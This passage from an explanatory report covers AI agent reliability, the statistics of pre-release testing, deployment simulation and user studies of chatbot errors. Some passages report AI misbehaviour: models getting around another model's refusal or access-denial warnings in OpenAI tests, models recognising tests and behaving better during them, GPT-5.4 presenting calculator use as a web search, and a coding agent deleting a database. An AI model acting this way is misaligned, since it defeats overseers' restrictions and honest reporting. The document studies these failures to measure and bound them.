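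Discrimination doesn't improve automatically in this way, and it has improved much less. The paper reports a general improvement on τ-bench but no clear one on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was still useless for choosing which results to accept. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of its runs and had a predictability score of 0.844. It would have scored almost as high, 0.837, if it had claimed 79.5% confidence every time.

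Agents handled technical faults well, but the test was mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software makes 20% of tool calls fail, then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. If the software ran as written, only about 2% of calls failed for good.

Rewording the requests reduced accuracy more. The tracker's scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy. The drops were larger on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few possible actions, whereas an agent on the open web may go off on a different search. GPT-4o may have caused some of the loss by dropping details when it reworded the requests, since the paper doesn't describe any check for this.

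Newer models broke far fewer rules. For every model, the most common violation on τ-bench was a money error, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o also judged the violations, so the counts depend on a model much weaker than some of those it judged.

### A mistake in the consistency score

In February, Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. These figures came from a faulty formula. It was meant to compare the spread of an agent's results with the largest possible spread at that success rate, but it calculated the two in different ways. For a task with k runs and a success rate p strictly between 0 and 1, it gave

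1 − [k/(k − 1) × p(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − k/(k − 1)

The success rate cancels out. With five runs the result is 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which the software rounded up to 0. A task that succeeded in four of five runs therefore got the same score as one that succeeded in two, and the metric was the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. The old results confirm this, since Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a score of 0.538, which is exactly 14 of the 26 tasks, and Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 0.423, or 11 of 26.

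Four readers pointed out the error, and the final version uses (2p − 1)² instead. With five runs, a task now scores 1 if all the outcomes agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two do. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. Part of the rise from the February figures is due to the new formula and isn't progress.

The corrected score has a smaller flaw. It is too high when each task is run only a few times. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but will average 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three, because a few runs often agree by chance. Some of the τ-bench results seem to come from three runs per task. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78, which is three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would total 130, and no number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%.

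Three runs are enough to work out roughly what happened on individual tasks. The table gives these estimates for GPT-5.5 and two older models, whose results come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Successful runs, out of 78 | 16 | 47 | 62 |
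| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tasks with three identical outcomes, out of 26 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Tasks that succeeded all three times | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Runs with a violation, out of 78 | 50 | 4 | 5 |

Claude 3 Haiku was nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5, but mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. The consistency score barely changed in two years, while the number of tasks an airline could rely on a model to complete rose from at most three to at least 18. For a customer, that is a large gain in dependability. The score doesn't reflect this gain because Rabanser and colleagues designed it to measure consistency separately from success.

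Violations fell from 64% of runs to about 6%, and nearly all of that drop came before GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, so at least one must have been in the highest category. One severe violation in 78 runs is far too many for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised.

GPT-5.5 was also much less consistent on the open web. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model gives an overall consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and doesn't always use the same one.

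### Long conversations and long tasks

People often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on complete requests and then on the same requests split into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and school mathematics. Performance was 39% lower on average when the requests were split. When the researchers put the pieces together in a single message, the models regained about 95% of their original performance, so most of the drop came from spreading the request over several messages. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then stick to that answer.

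Laban and colleagues also measured capability and reliability separately. They defined capability as the score a model reached in its best tenth of runs, and unreliability as the gap between its best and worst tenths. When a request was split across several messages, capability fell by about 16% and unreliability more than doubled. More capable models were also more reliable when given the complete request at once, but that advantage disappeared when the request was split, and even the best models became highly erratic.

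*AI's Reliability Gap* describes newer tests with similar results. Human-in-Loop-Bench removes information that an agent needs, so the agent has to notice what is missing and ask for it. Models solved about 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had complete information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to ask. LOCA-Bench varies how much material an agent must handle. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 96% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of material, but on only 14.7% with 256,000. A customer-service agent will face both missing information and large amounts of material, although neither test splits up a conversation as Laban and colleagues did.

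METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on each task, mostly in software, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. In August 2025, it estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and an 80% chance on tasks that take about 25 minutes. People told that a model can do two-hour tasks may not realise that it fails about half of them. Later models have raised both figures.

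METR's results also suggest that models are becoming more dependable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the lengths of tasks models complete with 50% and 80% success had been growing at about the same pace, doubling roughly every seven months, or every four months on the most recent data. When both lengths double, the model becomes more likely to complete any given task. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, each doubling cuts the odds of failure on a task by a little over 40%.

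### How many nines are enough

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they could be wrong that poor reliability is holding back the use of agents. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they chose the metrics before running the experiments. Reliability may also be improving fast, even if accuracy is improving faster. If the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. The researchers doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

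METR's curve gives a rough idea of how long each additional nine of reliability might take. If the odds of failure fall by a little over 40% with each doubling of the time horizon, cutting them to a tenth takes about four doublings, which is 16 months at the faster pace and 28 at the slower one. The success rate on a 25-minute task, which GPT-5 completed 80% of the time, would reach 99.9% after about ten doublings, or in three to six years. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the range METR has tested. Faster progress would shorten the wait.

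The remaining objection is that the other dimensions would not matter if accuracy were high enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, which would be consistent by definition, but consider it irrelevant while agents are far from perfect. However, higher accuracy improves consistency well before an agent is perfect. An agent whose failures are completely random handles a request correctly eight times in a row 43% of the time if its accuracy is 90%, 92% of the time if it is 99%, and 99% of the time if it is 99.9%, at which point it hardly matters whether the failures follow a pattern.

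Accuracy does much less to limit harm. When an agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails, it may misname a folder or delete a company's database, as Replit's coding agent did in 2025. High accuracy on a test is also weak evidence of how a model will handle requests that are worded differently from those in the test or spread over several messages.

Rabanser and colleagues don't derive their threshold of 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised high-stakes work, but the value formula used earlier for products offers a check. If nobody catches the agent's errors, it breaks even when the value of its successes equals the cost of its failures. For a success worth $2, the break-even points are:

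| Accuracy | Average cost of a failure at which the agent breaks even |
|---|---|
| 98% | $98 |
| 99.9% | About $2,000 |
| 99.999% | About $200,000 |

A requirement of three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) makes sense if the average failure does 1,000 to 100,000 times as much harm as a success does good. That ratio is plausible for an agent that controls industrial equipment or manages a hospital's prescriptions. The requirement is far too strict for an agent that changes seat reservations, where most mistakes require only an apology from the airline and a few minutes of someone's time.

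The threshold also counts all errors equally. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit applies only to catastrophes, and regulators allow minor faults to occur far more often. An agent that gets 2% of bookings slightly wrong but issues a ruinous refund once in ten million requests could be acceptable, while a 99.9% accurate agent would not be if every error were a ruinous refund. The paper's own safety score accounts for severity, so separate limits for minor and severe errors would fit it better than a single accuracy figure.

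An accuracy figure should also specify whether it applies to each step or to the whole task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it needs 99.99% accuracy on each step. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes can be less accurate on each step, so a company should set its requirement for the whole task, based on the result the customer gets.

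## How far testing before release can bound failures

A company that can tolerate only one ruinous refund in ten million requests needs evidence, preferably before release, that its agent meets that limit. A few thousand tests can show that a failure is uncommon, but showing that it is extremely rare takes far more tests than most companies can run and check. The result also holds only if customers use the product much as the testers did.

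### What a clean test shows

If a product fails on a share p of uses, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate compatible with passing every test, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the answer is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", a tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

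If a product passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A product that fails once in 1,000 uses would still pass all 3,000 tests 5% of the time, and with a million uses a day it would fail about 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests can't establish that.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures at that rate with a million uses a day |
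|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 every ten days |

One failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. One failure in 3,000 tests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.16%.

The tests also have to be independent. If a company writes 300 questions and rewords each of them ten times, it has 3,000 tests, but they may provide little more evidence than the original 300. In that case the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

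### Why testing alone cannot prove very low failure rates

In 1993, two papers on safety-critical software explained why engineers can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a test would have to run three times that long without a failure, which would take 34 years even with 10,000 copies running side by side.

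Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, there is about an even chance that it will fail within the same length of time again. So 3,000 clean conversations, with no other evidence, leave roughly even odds of a failure in the next 3,000. Anyone who expects a million clean conversations after testing 3,000 must base nearly all of that confidence on something other than the test.

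Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied the argument to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

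This argument applies only partly to language models, because a company can run thousands of copies at once and generate three million test answers without waiting years. Judging the answers is harder. At a minute each, it would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 people. An automatic grader is faster but makes mistakes of its own.

Most products don't need failure limits as strict as aviation's, and a few hundred tests may be enough for an agent that changes seat reservations. The 1993 argument that testing before release can't establish very low failure rates matters for the rare failures that ruin or injure someone.

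For those failures, a company can often use evidence other than testing. If ordinary code rejects every refund above $200, engineers can inspect that code instead of estimating how often the model would try to refund $20,000. This is probably the best reply to Butler and Finelli for a narrow product. It helps much less with a general assistant, because no simple rule in code can block false medical advice.

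A second safeguard may help less than it seems to. Suppose an agent attempts a bad refund once in 1,000 requests, and a checking program misses one bad refund in 1,000. If the two fail independently, one request in a million leads to a bad refund. But if the checker is a similar model that misreads the same confusing requests, it might miss half of the bad refunds, and one request in 2,000 would lead to a bad refund. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several separately written versions of a program. No experiment can show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

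### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

Once developers know that an agent sometimes deletes a database, they can block the command or keep a backup. They can't prepare in the same way for a kind of failure that never came up in testing.

The Good–Turing estimate, which Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays, can also measure the risk of failures that testing missed. Suppose testers record 200 failures and sort them by kind, and 30 kinds occur only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then about 30/200, or 15%. If the product fails on 2% of uses, about three uses in 1,000 will produce a new kind of failure.

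Marcel Böhme brought this idea to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as a search for new species. Engineers often test a program by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. Each route an input takes through the code counts as a species, and the share of inputs that took a route no other input took estimates the chance that the next input will take a new one. If the program has not crashed so far, that figure also gives a rough limit on the chance that the next input will crash it, because a crash would be a new route.

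Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt the idea to products such as AI agents. They point out that software testers usually want to cover all of a program's possible behaviour evenly, whereas the maker of an AI product wants to cover what its users will do. An input that no customer would send therefore matters little to the maker.

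They also deal with a problem that affects almost every real test. Developers look at the results as they come in and stop when the results look good. An ordinary 95% confidence limit is valid only for a single check whose timing was fixed in advance. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of false reassurance, would have about a 40% chance of misleading a team at least once. Checks on a growing set of results overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%.

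One method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that at least 1% of sessions will produce a new kind of failure. With the largest bet, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.01, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the claim is true, the game is at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore reject the claim if the gambler reaches $20, which takes about 300 sessions if none produces a new kind of failure. The 5% limit applies to the whole game, so the developer may check the total after every session.

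This matches the rule of three, since 3/300 is 1%. But a single new kind of failure would nearly bankrupt this gambler. A gambler who bets half as much needs 601 sessions to reach $20, but loses only about half the money when a new kind of failure appears. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting points. Later starting points help because each discovery leaves fewer new kinds of failure to find, so early discoveries shouldn't count against the product forever.

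Li and colleagues tried the method on SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents. The method gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checking, and even tighter than an uncorrected one, which is valid for only a single check.

The result still depends on how the developer defines a kind of failure. A developer could count "charged the wrong amount" as one kind or divide it into wrong currency, wrong number of passengers and forgotten discount. If broader categories reduced the 30 kinds seen once to 5, the estimate would drop from 15% to 2.5% without any change in the product. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it, which is sensible because it matches what the developer needs to know. The method also bounds only how often new kinds occur, not how much harm they do.

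### Forecasting the worst input

The same input can produce a good answer thousands of times and then a bad one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 requests that models are supposed to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

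Ten thousand answers per request is too many for a routine test. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. If a particular bad answer is 100 times as likely in the altered version as in the original, it counts as one hundredth of a failure. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

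An estimate for one request, however, is a poor guide to another, because harmless rewording has changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Developers also search for prompts that make the model fail, which they call red teaming, but as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, finding such a prompt doesn't establish how often the failure occurs.

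Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of inputs to forecast the worst case in a much larger one. They start with each input's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that this input produces a given bad output when the model answers it repeatedly. They convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural ones. A probability of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, and 50% has a score of 0.37. Among the worst inputs, the scores tend to follow a straight line. If one input in n has a score of ψ or higher, then

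log(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then solve for ψ at a larger n:

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this last equation with the wrong sign in front of b, although the equation before it is correct.

Suppose that a is −4 and the worst of 1,000 inputs has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. Then b is −14.64. For 100,000 inputs, log n is 11.51, so ψ is −0.78, which corresponds to a probability of 11%. (With the misprinted sign, the answer would be 99.9%.) The same line gives the other forecasts in this table:

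| Number of inputs | Forecast for the worst input |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 29% |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 inputs once would almost certainly have seen no failure from the worst one. Among 100,000 inputs, the worst is forecast to fail about 11% of the time. This forecast is sensitive to the slope a. It would be 23% if a were −3 and 6% if a were −5.

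Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024 with requests for dangerous information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates can lead a company to release a dangerous product, while overestimates may delay a product unnecessarily.

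The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, those off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

Another experiment was closer to ordinary products. The inputs were instructions that set a model up as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, and the bad output was a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the worst case were wrong by five percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no input in the small set had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

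The total risk depends on all the inputs, not just the worst one. If each of 10,000 inputs has a 0.05% chance of producing a bad output, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk better than the simpler method did.

Researchers have tested forecasts of bad outputs for sets of inputs up to about 1,000 times the size of the original set. They expect the trend behind the forecasts to hold for billions of inputs, but nobody has checked that. The developer also has to know which bad output to look for, so this method can't replace an estimate of kinds of failure not yet seen.

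### When tests differ from use

All these limits assume that the test inputs come from the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that real users send. Suppose a travel assistant fails on 0.1% of routine requests and 5% of unusual ones. If unusual requests make up 10% of the test, the measured failure rate is 0.59%. If they make up 30% of real requests, the actual rate is 1.57%. A larger test with the same mix would make the 0.59% estimate more precise but would not correct it.

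A developer who knows both mixes of requests can correct for this by giving the unusual requests more weight, and Li and colleagues extend their method to such cases. But the maker of a new product usually doesn't know what people will ask. Users also change their habits as they learn what a product can do, and people who want to misuse it keep trying until something works.

Two tests of nearly the same behaviour can give very different results. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol office tasks in which a second model had just refused to allow a command. Astra never tried to get around the refusal, while Sol did in 5% of runs. In a similar test, the obstacle was a system warning, such as an error denying access. Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. A company that had run only the first test might have concluded that Astra respects restrictions. OpenAI cautions that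 a test without failures doesn't establish how the model will behave in other settings.

Models can also often recognise a test, and may behave better during one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests, and mistook about 5% of the records from real use for tests. Clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

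### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI addresses these problems by replaying real conversations, as it did to forecast concealed uncertainty in GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model writes a fresh reply to each conversation, and automatic graders count the bad replies. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also use another program to search for new kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

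OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the real rate of some misbehaviour was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7. In 13 cases, a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's older test, which uses difficult prompts, did so in 7.

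But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model worked about as well as replaying conversations. The replay was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds, but no better on average. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. So replaying conversations is most useful when a company most needs a warning, because the new model behaves differently from the old one.

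The replay also led to a forecast that was far too low for how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, and estimate that without those differences the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If they are right, better engineering can remove most of the large errors.

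OpenAI still doesn't expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a product that handles 100 million messages a day would have 500 failures a day. A search of about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 after its release found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that it would very probably have found any kind that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming the search detects every kind that appears at least ten times.

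A company that builds its product on another company's model can't simply rely on OpenAI's figures. The main study excluded business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Public collections of conversations are a weaker substitute. With WildChat, which researchers collected in 2023 and 2024, forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. A company that has its own customers' conversations can replay those if its privacy terms allow it.

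OpenAI also selects difficult conversations for separate tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, describes three sets: conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, conversations that depend heavily on facts, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each set.

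The same card shows how much results from a difficult test can differ from those in real use. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable replies rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In an experiment with real traffic, OpenAI saw no increase. It released the update and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Both results may be correct, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But a company with only the simulated result would not have known whether to expect three times as many bad replies in real use.

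### Updates and grading errors

A test result applies to the version the company tested, so a strict application of the rule of three restarts the count of tests at zero after an update. This is often too pessimistic, since the previous model's rates were a good guide to GPT-5.4's. But an update can also introduce a new fault, as GPT-5.1 did with the calculator trick, and tests of the older version can't reveal it.

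Failure rates change even while the model stays the same. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed the model's standing instructions during that time, so it isn't clear how much of the variation came from users.

Changes to a test can make an old forecast impossible to check. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it acknowledges that it then changed its replay software too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. The company says it will prioritize such comparisons in future cards.

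Graders can also miss failures. If a grader catches a share s of them, then n tests without a reported failure give a limit of 3/(ns) on the failure rate instead of 3/n. For 3,000 tests and a grader that catches 80% of failures, the limit rises only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.125%. For a subtle error that the grader catches only 10% of the time, such as a plausible but false legal citation, the limit is 1%. If the grader never recognises the error, the tests give no limit.

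People can check some of the grader's decisions to estimate s. Li and colleagues also show how to combine a cheap automatic grader with a smaller number of reliable judgements without losing the statistical guarantee. Simple mistakes in the set-up can also make scores wrong. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing them because it had configured the test wrongly.

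### Patching known failures

Developers fix the failures that testers find, after which the same questions are no longer a fair test. In an early example, the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times in January 2022 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. The answers contradicted each other, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. When he asked again in March, GPT-3 twice gave the same sensible warning.

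Smith suspected that OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors were correcting the model's answers by hand. OpenAI said it did not hire people to edit answers, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. The contractors had produced training data for InstructGPT. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since a reader who repeated one of Smith's questions got several different answers.

GPT-3's good answers to Smith's published questions were poor evidence that it would answer similar ones well. It learned to recommend a match over a bat for starting a campfire, but when Smith asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, it replied that there was no definitive answer.

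How much patching helps depends on how many kinds of failure a product has. Suppose it has 1,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100,000 uses, so it fails on 1% of uses. In 10,000 tests, the developers will see about 100 failures of about 95 kinds. If they fix all 95 completely, the failure rate drops only to about 0.9%. When they run the same 10,000 tests again, they may well find no failures, and the rule of three would give a limit of 0.03%. At a million uses a day, that limit implies at most 300 failures a day, but the product would produce about 9,000.

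In the first round of tests, about 90 of the 100 failures were of a kind that occurred only once, so by the Good–Turing estimate, about 90% of the next failures will be of a new kind. If the product had only ten kinds of failure, each occurring once in 1,000 uses, the testers would have seen each kind about ten times, and fixing them would have removed nearly all the failures. The developers can distinguish these cases by counting the kinds they saw only once. They can also check the result by running another 10,000 tests with questions they have never used.

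## Whether users catch the errors

Even the best testing a company can afford will miss some failures, so many companies rely on users to notice them. In experiments, people caught few errors on questions they could not have answered themselves, and some did worse with a chatbot than without one. They caught more when they could compare the answer with something in front of them, or had just learned that the chatbot's earlier answers were wrong.

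### Medical advice from a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 adults in the UK decided what they would do in medical scenarios if they were at home. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

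| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

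The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts the control group's success rate at just under half. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

The first problem arose before the models had made a useful suggestion. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, but participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16 conversations.

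The second loss was larger. When a model mentioned a relevant condition, at most half of the participants included one in their answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Two people who described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage got opposite advice. The model told one to seek emergency care and told the other, who had no way of knowing this, to lie down in a dark room.

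So a company that relies on its users to catch errors can lose value in two ways. Users may act on wrong answers, and they may fail to benefit from right ones. The value-per-use formula doesn't account for the second loss.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and the tidy cases on which developers test models. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini that interviews people about their symptoms in the Fitbit app. The study randomly assigned participants to one of five styles of questioning. Good questions could narrow the gap, but the user still has to choose among the model's suggestions.

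Bean and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024, with participants who were not ill. They expect newer models to score higher on their own but don't know whether users would benefit. Newer products still make serious errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's health product, launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The product told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers pose such cases affects the failure rate they measure. Whatever the true rate, users can catch this mistake only if they know that ketoacidosis needs emergency care, and users who knew that would probably not have asked how soon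 to seek it.

Developers can't easily replace human participants with simulated ones. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. Its scores also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations starts from what people typed, but it measures only the quality of the model's reply, not what the user does with it.

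### Wrong answers about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people decline to answer a question when they have no good answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants could always say they didn't know.

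In the last experiment, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in search engines. Some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder at every question. The last column here is the remainder after subtracting the published figures in the other two.

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
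| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Since the advice was almost always wrong, people avoided a wrong answer about 8% of the time when no money was at stake and 21% of the time when it was. Both rates are below the 62% of errors that users had to catch for the product to break even in the earlier worked example. The participants who saw the AI's answers and had money at stake lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, although answering "I don't know" would have cost them nothing. Those without AI lost less than a cent.

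The AI also made people more confident. In an earlier experiment in the series, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, although people with AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it.

Most people find that chatbots usually get simple facts right, and nothing marked these questions as exceptions, so it would be unfair to call these participants careless. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily if the advice were usually right. But users of a consumer product are in a similar position when it makes an occasional mistake, because the wrong answer looks like the right ones.

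An AI's errors can mislead people even when they have the correct information. In *When Hallucinations Travel*, participants in two experiments (295 and 242 people) read standard information about medicines, received an AI reply containing invented claims of varying severity, and then chose a medicine. In the first experiment, more severe inventions changed how people understood a risk and made them less sure where a claim had come from, especially when the AI had made up a causal mechanism. In the second, participants explained their choice aloud. Those who had received more severe inventions used more of the AI's claims, evaluated them less critically and relied less on the original information.

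Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that chatbots changed the sentiment of real product reviews in 26.5% of cases. Few shoppers would notice, because people read AI summaries to avoid reading the reviews.

### Who checks

A literature review announced by Analysis Group (2026), a consulting firm, distinguishes skepticism (recognising that a response may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it in a decision). To catch an error, the user has to suspect the response, check it and then not rely on it. If each of these three steps succeeds 85% of the time, the user catches about 61% of errors, slightly too few for the product in the worked example.

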